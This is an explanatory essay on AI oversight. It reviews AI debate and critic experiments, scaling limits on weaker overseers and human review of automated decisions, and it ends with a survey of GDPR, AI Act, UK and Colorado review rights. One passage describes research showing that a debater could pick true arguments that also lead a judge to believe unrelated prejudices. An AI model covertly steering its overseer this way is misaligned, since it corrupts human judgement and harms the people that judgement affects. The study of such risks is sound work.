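Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions that were met only in the successful cases. The critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than a judge who sees only the solution. The judge must also treat the critic's objections as claims to verify. In the successful cases, judges did some checking of their own in at least 91 per cent of their correct verdicts after full debates. With one unsuccessful combination, that share fell from 82 per cent in consultancy to 31 per cent with a critic.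 The judge tended to summarise the objection instead of working through it.

Both conditions were met in three cases and neither in the other two, so the experiment can't show how much each one matters. The judges were AI models, and a person may find it much harder to work through an objection to a computer program. The results still give a developer two things to measure before relying on a critic.

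Long debates may also be unnecessary. A single message from the critic gave almost all of the benefit, and in the successful cases further rounds left the judge's verdict unchanged 94 to 99 per cent of the time. The judge's accuracy was within three points of the critic's, so following the critic's verdict would have worked about as well as asking the judge.

Other research suggests that debate becomes less reliable as the judge falls further behind. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, used Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare their strength. If an overseer has a rating of *G* at some task and the system it oversees has a rating of *H*, the overseer's chance of success is:

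$$\frac{1}{1+10^{(H-G)/400}}$$

An overseer whose rating at a task is 400 points below that of the system it oversees succeeds about 9 per cent of the time. General ability doesn't translate equally into skill at every task, so Engels and colleagues measured how the ratings for each task rose with a model's general rating. From this they estimated that debate would succeed 51.7 per cent of the time when the gap in general ability is 400 points, even with models of intermediate ability overseeing one another in steps. A judge who picks a side at random succeeds 50 per cent of the time, so debate would add almost nothing.

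The same experiments had a more encouraging result on three of four sets of questions, where more capable models were better judges but no better at misleading a judge. All the judges were AI models, and people may have different weaknesses. Carro and colleagues' participants improved after debates even though Opus 4.5 probably knew much more about the topics than they did. But they started below chance, so they had more room to improve than an AI judge that was already right 85 per cent of the time.

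### An AI challenger before a human judge

An organisation could use these ideas by letting one AI system dispute another's outputs before an official. Suppose that a benefits system is wrong in a share *e* of its decisions. A challenger disputes a share *h* of the wrong decisions and a share *f* of the right ones. The official settles a share *j* of the disputes correctly, whichever side is right. The procedure then produces fewer errors than following the system every time if:

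$$j\,h\,e>(1-j)\,f\,(1-e)$$

The condition has the same form as the one for ordinary appeals, but here the AI challenger chooses which decisions to dispute.

If the challenger has to dispute every decision, *h* and *f* are both 1, and the condition becomes *j* > 1 − *e*. The official must then be right more often than the system. For a system that is 95 per cent accurate, that means being right more than 95 per cent of the time, and none of the human judges in these experiments came close to that.

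A challenger that can stay silent does much better. Suppose that the benefits system makes 1,000 decisions, 50 of them wrong, and that the official settles 70 per cent of disputes correctly, about as often as Rahman and colleagues' participants were right after a debate:

| What the challenger disputes | Errors if the system always prevails | Errors if the challenger always prevails | Errors if the official decides |
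|---|---|---|---|
| Every decision | 50 | 950 | 300 |
| 40 wrong decisions and 95 right ones | 50 | 105 | about 50 |
| 40 wrong decisions and 19 right ones | 50 | 29 | about 28 |

In the last case, the official nearly halves the errors, but the office could get almost the same result by letting the challenger win every dispute. Her judgement therefore makes the results more accurate only if it leaves fewer errors than either always siding with the system or always siding with the challenger. If it doesn't, the office may still want her to hear claimants or take responsibility for decisions.

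She is most likely to beat both if the challenger gives her something she can check. For example, it might show her two entries where the system counted the same payslip twice. If this raises her accuracy in disputes from 70 to 90 per cent, errors in the last case fall to about 16. She should also know how often the challenger's objections have been right in similar cases. In a close dispute, she should lean towards the challenger in the last row of the table, where 68 per cent of its objections are right, but towards the system in the row above, where only 30 per cent are.

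The office should test whether the official finds the real error as well as whether she reaches the right verdict. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) point out in *FindTheFlaws* that research on oversight has mostly measured only the verdict. If the official reverses a refusal because she wrongly thinks the system misread a date, the real error, a double-counted payslip, stays in the file and may lead to another refusal next year.

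A debate can have harmful effects even when the verdict is correct. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) argue in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater can often choose among several true arguments that would all win. It could pick ones that also lead the judge to believe something else, such as that claimants from a certain town are dishonest. In their mathematical model, a debater can convey a little of this extra information in each round without affecting the verdict, and the total can grow with the number of rounds. This is another reason to prefer one short objection to a long debate.

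An office could test the procedure on old claims with known outcomes by comparing four sets of decisions: the system's own, those the challenger would have changed, those of officials who see only the system's output, and those of officials who also see the challenger's objections. The claims should include the system's real mistakes at about their normal rate, because a test in which half the outputs were wrong would make deferring to the system look much less reliable than it is.

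Such a test is impossible when nobody can establish the right answer, as when a laboratory must choose between two lines of research. Without a reliable record of the system's performance, the laboratory has no strong reason to defer to it, and hearing a second system's objections may well be worth the time. But the laboratory cannot measure whether the debate improved its choice. Elasky and colleagues hope that critics will help with such questions by pointing out hidden assumptions or flaws in an experiment's design, but they tested only problems with known answers.

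## What the law requires and how review works under it

Someone who wants a bank or an employer to reconsider an AI system's output has to rely on whatever review the law provides. Legislators in the European Union, Britain and Colorado have created rights to review, mainly for people affected by an organisation's important decisions about them. These rights apply whether or not the system is more accurate than the person who reviews its output.

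### Article 22 and the credit agencies

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone a loan or a job can qualify. An organisation may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. When it relies on a law, that law must contain suitable safeguards.

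The GDPR also entitles her to meaningful information about the logic of such a decision and its likely consequences. The organisation must give her this information when it obtains her data, and again if she asks.

The word "solely" left a gap because, if a bank refused a loan based on a credit agency's score, the agency could say that it had refused nobody and the bank could say that its staff had made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice partly closed this gap in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that the agency's automated calculation of a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A German court had found that a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The Court of Justice did not settle how much weaker a score's influence on the lender could be and still count.

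The ruling matters most for systems that judge better than people. The better a score predicts repayment, the more reason a lender has to draw strongly on it, and the more likely Article 22 is to apply to the agency.

In February 2025, the court ruled on how much the person may learn. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the customer's data. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result might be. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

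Telling people how different data would have changed the result gives them a counterfactual explanation. Freiesleben and colleagues showed that such an explanation can't establish that a particular refusal was wrong. A customer who suspects that the file contains someone else's debts needs to know which data the agency used. Draft guidelines from the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, dated April 2026, come closer to meeting that need. According to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM*, organisations should, under the draft, describe the process in general terms to everyone, usually before they decide. The draft also describes specific explanations, which cover the personal data that counted in an individual decision and essential elements of the algorithm, such as the weight of each factor.

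### Uber's deactivated drivers

In August 2026, the Dutch authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros for breaking Article 22 and for telling drivers too little about its automated decisions. The case concerned events between 2018 and 2022 and began with complaints from 171 French drivers, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. That figure counts only the drivers who complained, not everyone whose account Uber deactivated. The Dutch authority handled the case because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

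Uber's software temporarily deactivated the accounts of drivers it suspected of fraud or whose customer ratings were too low. If the ratings stayed low, the deactivation became permanent. CNIL, the French data protection authority, worked on the case with its Dutch counterpart. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) explains that these were automated decisions because of "the complete absence of human intervention in the decision-making process". They were significant because a driver with a blocked account can't earn money through Uber.

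Uber has appealed. It says suspensions for suspected fraud were generally short and that it permanently deactivated no accounts without human review, according to TechRadar's *'A computer should not make decisions on its own'*. The courts may therefore have to decide what happened as well as what the law means.

Because the authority found no human review at all, its decision doesn't show how much review would have been enough. Earlier Dutch litigation is more informative on this point. Uber told the Amsterdam District Court that a specialised team investigated each fraud signal, and that two members had to agree before the company deactivated an account. The court accepted this as meaningful human intervention, according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*. In April 2023, however, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber's human reviews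 were only a symbolic act (Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023)). Requiring two people to approve each decision is therefore not enough if a court finds that they don't actually examine the case.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed turning Article 22 from an individual right into a set of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* notes that under this proposal, an organisation could let a system decide alone even if a person could have made the decision.

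### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems as well as the decisions people make with them. It classes many systems as high-risk, including those used to sort job applicants, assess creditworthiness and decide who qualifies for public benefits.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which Article 14 calls automation bias. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties apply even when the system only gives recommendations and a person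 makes the final decision.

Awareness is a modest goal. On-screen reminders did not help the students in Skitka's study, and even the trained physicians in Qazi's study did much worse when given flawed advice. A developer might satisfy this part of Article 14 with a warning and some training, even if overseers still missed most errors. Green would require someone to measure how many errors overseers catch, but the article does not.

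The rule is stricter for systems that identify people at a distance, for example from camera footage. With some exceptions for police and border authorities, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If each person wrongly confirms half of false matches, and their mistakes are independent, a quarter of false matches get through. If the same resemblance misleads both people, the second check catches far fewer of the first person's mistakes.

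Article 86 gives a person the right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and she thinks it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the protection in Article 22, this right still applies when an official has genuinely considered the case. But she needs another law to get the decision changed.

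Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to think that someone has broken the Act can complain to the national authority that supervises AI products. The complaint need not concern a decision about the complainant, so a union or a campaigning organisation could report a pattern across many cases. The authority must take complaints into account in its work, but Article 85 does not oblige it to reconsider anyone's loan application or benefit claim.

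The requirements for high-risk systems were originally due to start in August 2026. According to the National Law Review, they will not apply until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, credit and benefits. Articles 85 and 86 are in a different chapter from Article 14, but the right to an explanation still depends on a system being high-risk, so it is unclear how useful that right will be before then.

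### The British approach

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since relaxed its rules on automated decisions. On 5 February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the British version with Articles 22A to 22D. An organisation may now generally automate a significant decision if it tells the person about it and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The old restrictions largely remain for sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces the law, describes this as a change from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards", according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*.

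The law firm Mills & Reeve points out in *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) that Uber's process might also have been unlawful in Britain, because the company would still have had to inform drivers and offer them a human review.

Article 22A treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The ICO published draft guidance on this phrase on 31 March 2026 and closed its consultation on 29 May. Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment* says the final guidance is expected later in 2026, ahead of a statutory code of practice.

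Under the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a person must be able to have real influence over the decision before it takes effect, and must have the authority, discretion and competence to alter it. If she applies the system's result without considering whether it was appropriate, the decision is solely automated. Designing the system doesn't count as involvement, because the designers finish their work long before anyone applies the system to a particular person.

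The ICO talked to more than 30 employers about their use of automated tools in recruitment. Most believed their tools only supported human decisions. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* concludes that many are probably making solely automated decisions without the required safeguards. The employers took part voluntarily and the ICO did not audit them, so the finding doesn't show how common the problem is. The ICO also cites a survey of 1,000 human resources and recruitment professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37 per cent reported fully automating rejections.

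In one of the ICO's case studies, a tool rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager knows she should review all the scores, but she concentrates on the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers the rejections of the red candidates solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. A single recruitment round can therefore include genuine review for successful candidates but not for everyone who is rejected.

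This way of reviewing also misses suitable candidates whom the tool didn't rate green. Suppose the tool rates 100 of 1,000 candidates green, including 20 who are unsuitable, and 40 suitable candidates are among the other 900. A manager who reads only the green applications can find the 20 unsuitable candidates but not the 40 suitable ones. Later results won't reveal those 40 either, because the employer doesn't learn how rejected candidates would have performed.

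The ICO lets employers either involve a person meaningfully in the decision about every candidate or accept that they are automating decisions and provide the safeguards. *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2026) predicts that many employers will choose the safeguards, because reviewing every candidate will often be impractical when there are many applications. Reviewing 10,000 applications for three minutes each would take 500 hours.

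### Colorado and the Houston teachers

The United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 22. Colorado has an Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Safety Act, and the state's Department of Law published an interim draft of the detailed rules on 6 October 2026. The rulemaking concerns what organisations must disclose and how people can correct their data or have a decision reconsidered.

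Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student who filed a comment on the draft, explains in Contestability's *Making review rights usable* why naming the type of data is not enough. An applicant who learns that an employer considered her "employment information" doesn't know what to check. If the employer tells her that it recorded four months of relevant experience and required twelve, she can check the record or argue that the employer misapplied the requirement. Thornhill also wants organisations to record, during each review, what the human reviewer actually considered. Colorado may not have adopted any of these proposals.

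In 2017, a federal court in Texas considered a case in which teachers had no way to check their performance scores. Houston's public school district used a program called EVAAS to estimate each teacher's effect on pupils' test results, and could dismiss teachers with low scores. SAS, the company behind EVAAS, treated the code as a trade secret, so teachers could not recalculate their scores. The district also acknowledged that correcting one teacher's data would mean rerunning the whole analysis, which might change every other teacher's score.

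The court allowed the teachers' claim to go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check their scores and could lose their jobs because of an error. It rejected their separate argument that the district had no rational basis for using the scores. The surviving claim therefore did not depend on how well EVAAS measured teaching on average. The district later settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify. The claim relied on the constitutional guarantee of due process, which binds public bodies but not private employers.

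### Whether a less accurate reviewer can meet the tests

Regulators judge whether a review is genuine largely by the reviewer's authority, competence and information, and she needs enough time to use them. Suppose that she decides 85 per cent of cases correctly, while the system she reviews decides 95 per cent correctly:

| Test | What she needs | Whether she can meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Power to change the result without being penalised for it | Yes, if her employer gives it to her |
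| Information | The person's file, any new evidence and the system's known weaknesses | Yes, as far as someone has collected and disclosed them |
| Time | Long enough to consider each case | Yes, but this may be expensive |
| Competence | The ability to understand the system and judge whether its output is appropriate | Only in part |

Reviewers' authority depends on how their employer treats them as well as on their job descriptions. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) summarises early ICO advice that reviewers must be confident that nobody will penalise them for overriding a system. A reviewer who has to justify every override to her manager, but not her approvals, has less authority in practice than her job description gives her.

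The most demanding standard for the information and time a reviewer needs applies when a person requests human intervention after an automated decision. European guidance quoted by the ICO calls for a "thorough assessment of all the relevant data", including anything new that the person provides. The statutes set no minimum review time, but 15 seconds is too short to assess a file thoroughly.

Competence is the hardest requirement to meet for a reviewer who is less accurate than the system. Inside Privacy reports that, under the British draft, a reviewer should have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. A less accurate reviewer can learn all this, but if competence also means being able to tell whether a prediction is right, she will usually fall short. In the earlier example, when she disagrees with the system, she is right only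 23 per cent of the time.

A reviewer who cannot improve on the prediction can still genuinely review the facts and rules behind a decision, as an adjudicator does when hearing an appeal. None of the statutes distinguishes reviewing the facts and rules from improving on the prediction, but an operator could do so by telling reviewers which questions to decide themselves and when they should normally defer.

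A reviewer who sensibly defers to a system can seem not to be doing her job. The ICO's early advice was that if reviewers routinely agree with a system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its outputs, the decisions may count as solely automated. A reviewer might therefore be tempted to override the system occasionally to prove her independence. With these accuracies, most such overrides would replace a correct decision with a wrong one. A record of what she considered in each case, like the one Thornhill proposes, is better evidence of a genuine review than how often she disagreed.

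Someone who accepts the track-record argument would follow the more accurate system every time. Under the British test, a reviewer who does this without considering the individual case is not meaningfully involved, so the decision is solely automated even if a person signs it. A British employer can openly choose this policy and provide the safeguards. A company in the EU can choose it for significant decisions only on the basis of a contract, a law or explicit consent.

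Admitting that a decision is automated can also lead to better reviews. If the employer with 10,000 applications spends its 500 hours on candidates who contest their rejections, and 200 do so, each gets two and a half hours instead of three minutes. Those candidates can also bring evidence that the tool never had. But a wrongly rejected candidate who doesn't contest the decision gets no review.

### How often people ask for a review

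No published figures appear to show how many people ask for human review under these laws or how often a review changes the decision. The fine against Uber shows that regulators can punish a company for not providing review, but not how well review works when a company does provide it.

In a Dutch survey published in April 2026, nearly two in five people did not know that they had a right to human intervention, according to PPC Land's *Most Dutch people do not know their rights when algorithms decide*. Those people are unlikely to ask for it by name. The survey doesn't show how many of the others would know where to send a request or think it worth the trouble.

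In Britain, the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a government survey in which 84 per cent of organisations using AI said they check its outputs, 67 per cent reported significant checking and 2 per cent had no oversight. The answers are self-reported and cover all kinds of AI use. The ICO's findings on recruitment are a reason for caution, since most of those employers also thought that people were meaningfully involved. Another survey found that only 1 per cent of British businesses that handle digital personal data, and 10 per cent of large ones, used automated decision-making in 2024. The ICO notes that many organisations describe their systems as decision support instead.

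If operators did publish the number of reviews and reversals, readers would have to interpret them carefully. Suppose that a bank's system refuses 10,000 applicants, 200 ask for a review and the reviewer reverses 60 refusals. This doesn't mean that 30 per cent of the contested refusals were wrong, because the reviewer makes mistakes too. If *s* is the share that were wrong and *r* is her accuracy, the share she reverses is:

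$$r\,s+(1-r)(1-s)$$

With an accuracy of 85 per cent and a reversal rate of 30 per cent, *s* is about 21 per cent. About 36 of the 60 reversals correct an error, and the other 24 or so create one. The figures are also a poor guide to the 9,800 people who did not ask for review, since those who contest a decision may have stronger cases than those who don't. To find out how well review works, a regulator would need to have a random sample of refusals, including uncontested ones, checked against better evidence.

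### Outputs that the rules leave out

Both versions of the GDPR offer these protections only when no person was meaningfully involved. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaigning organisation, warned the ICO that this leaves a loophole in which the system makes all the meaningful decisions and a human presses a button (EPIC). The ICO's test closes the loophole for officials who approve everything unread, if the regulator finds out. It doesn't help when someone genuinely considers wrong advice and accepts it. The radiologists in the X-ray experiment who followed inaccurate advice had authority and relevant expertise, and they examined the images. If a patient's doctor does the same, the decision is not solely automated, so the patient can't use Article 22 to contest it.

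The AI Act covers some advisory systems but doesn't always give the people affected a right to an explanation. A program that reads heart scans may be high-risk because it is a medical device, in which case Article 14 will apply. But the right to an explanation in Article 86 covers only uses listed in Annex III, which includes systems for triaging emergency patients but not diagnostic software in general. Patients may have rights under medical law, such as a right to sue for negligence, but these don't necessarily entitle them to an explanation of the software's role.

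According to Inside Privacy, Britain's draft guidance excludes systems that only apply rules people have already set, such as a machine that accepts some types of payment card and declines others. If regulators interpreted this exclusion broadly, it might also cover a system like the Australian benefits formula, which applied a simple rule that officials had set.

If someone asks a language model about her symptoms and stays at home because of the answer, the right to contest a decision does not apply, because no organisation has made a decision about her. The same is true when a laboratory follows an AI system's research plan or a mathematician relies on an AI-written proof. An economic forecast that leads a government to raise taxes may affect millions of people, but it is not a decision about any one of them, so none of them can demand a human review of it under Article 22.
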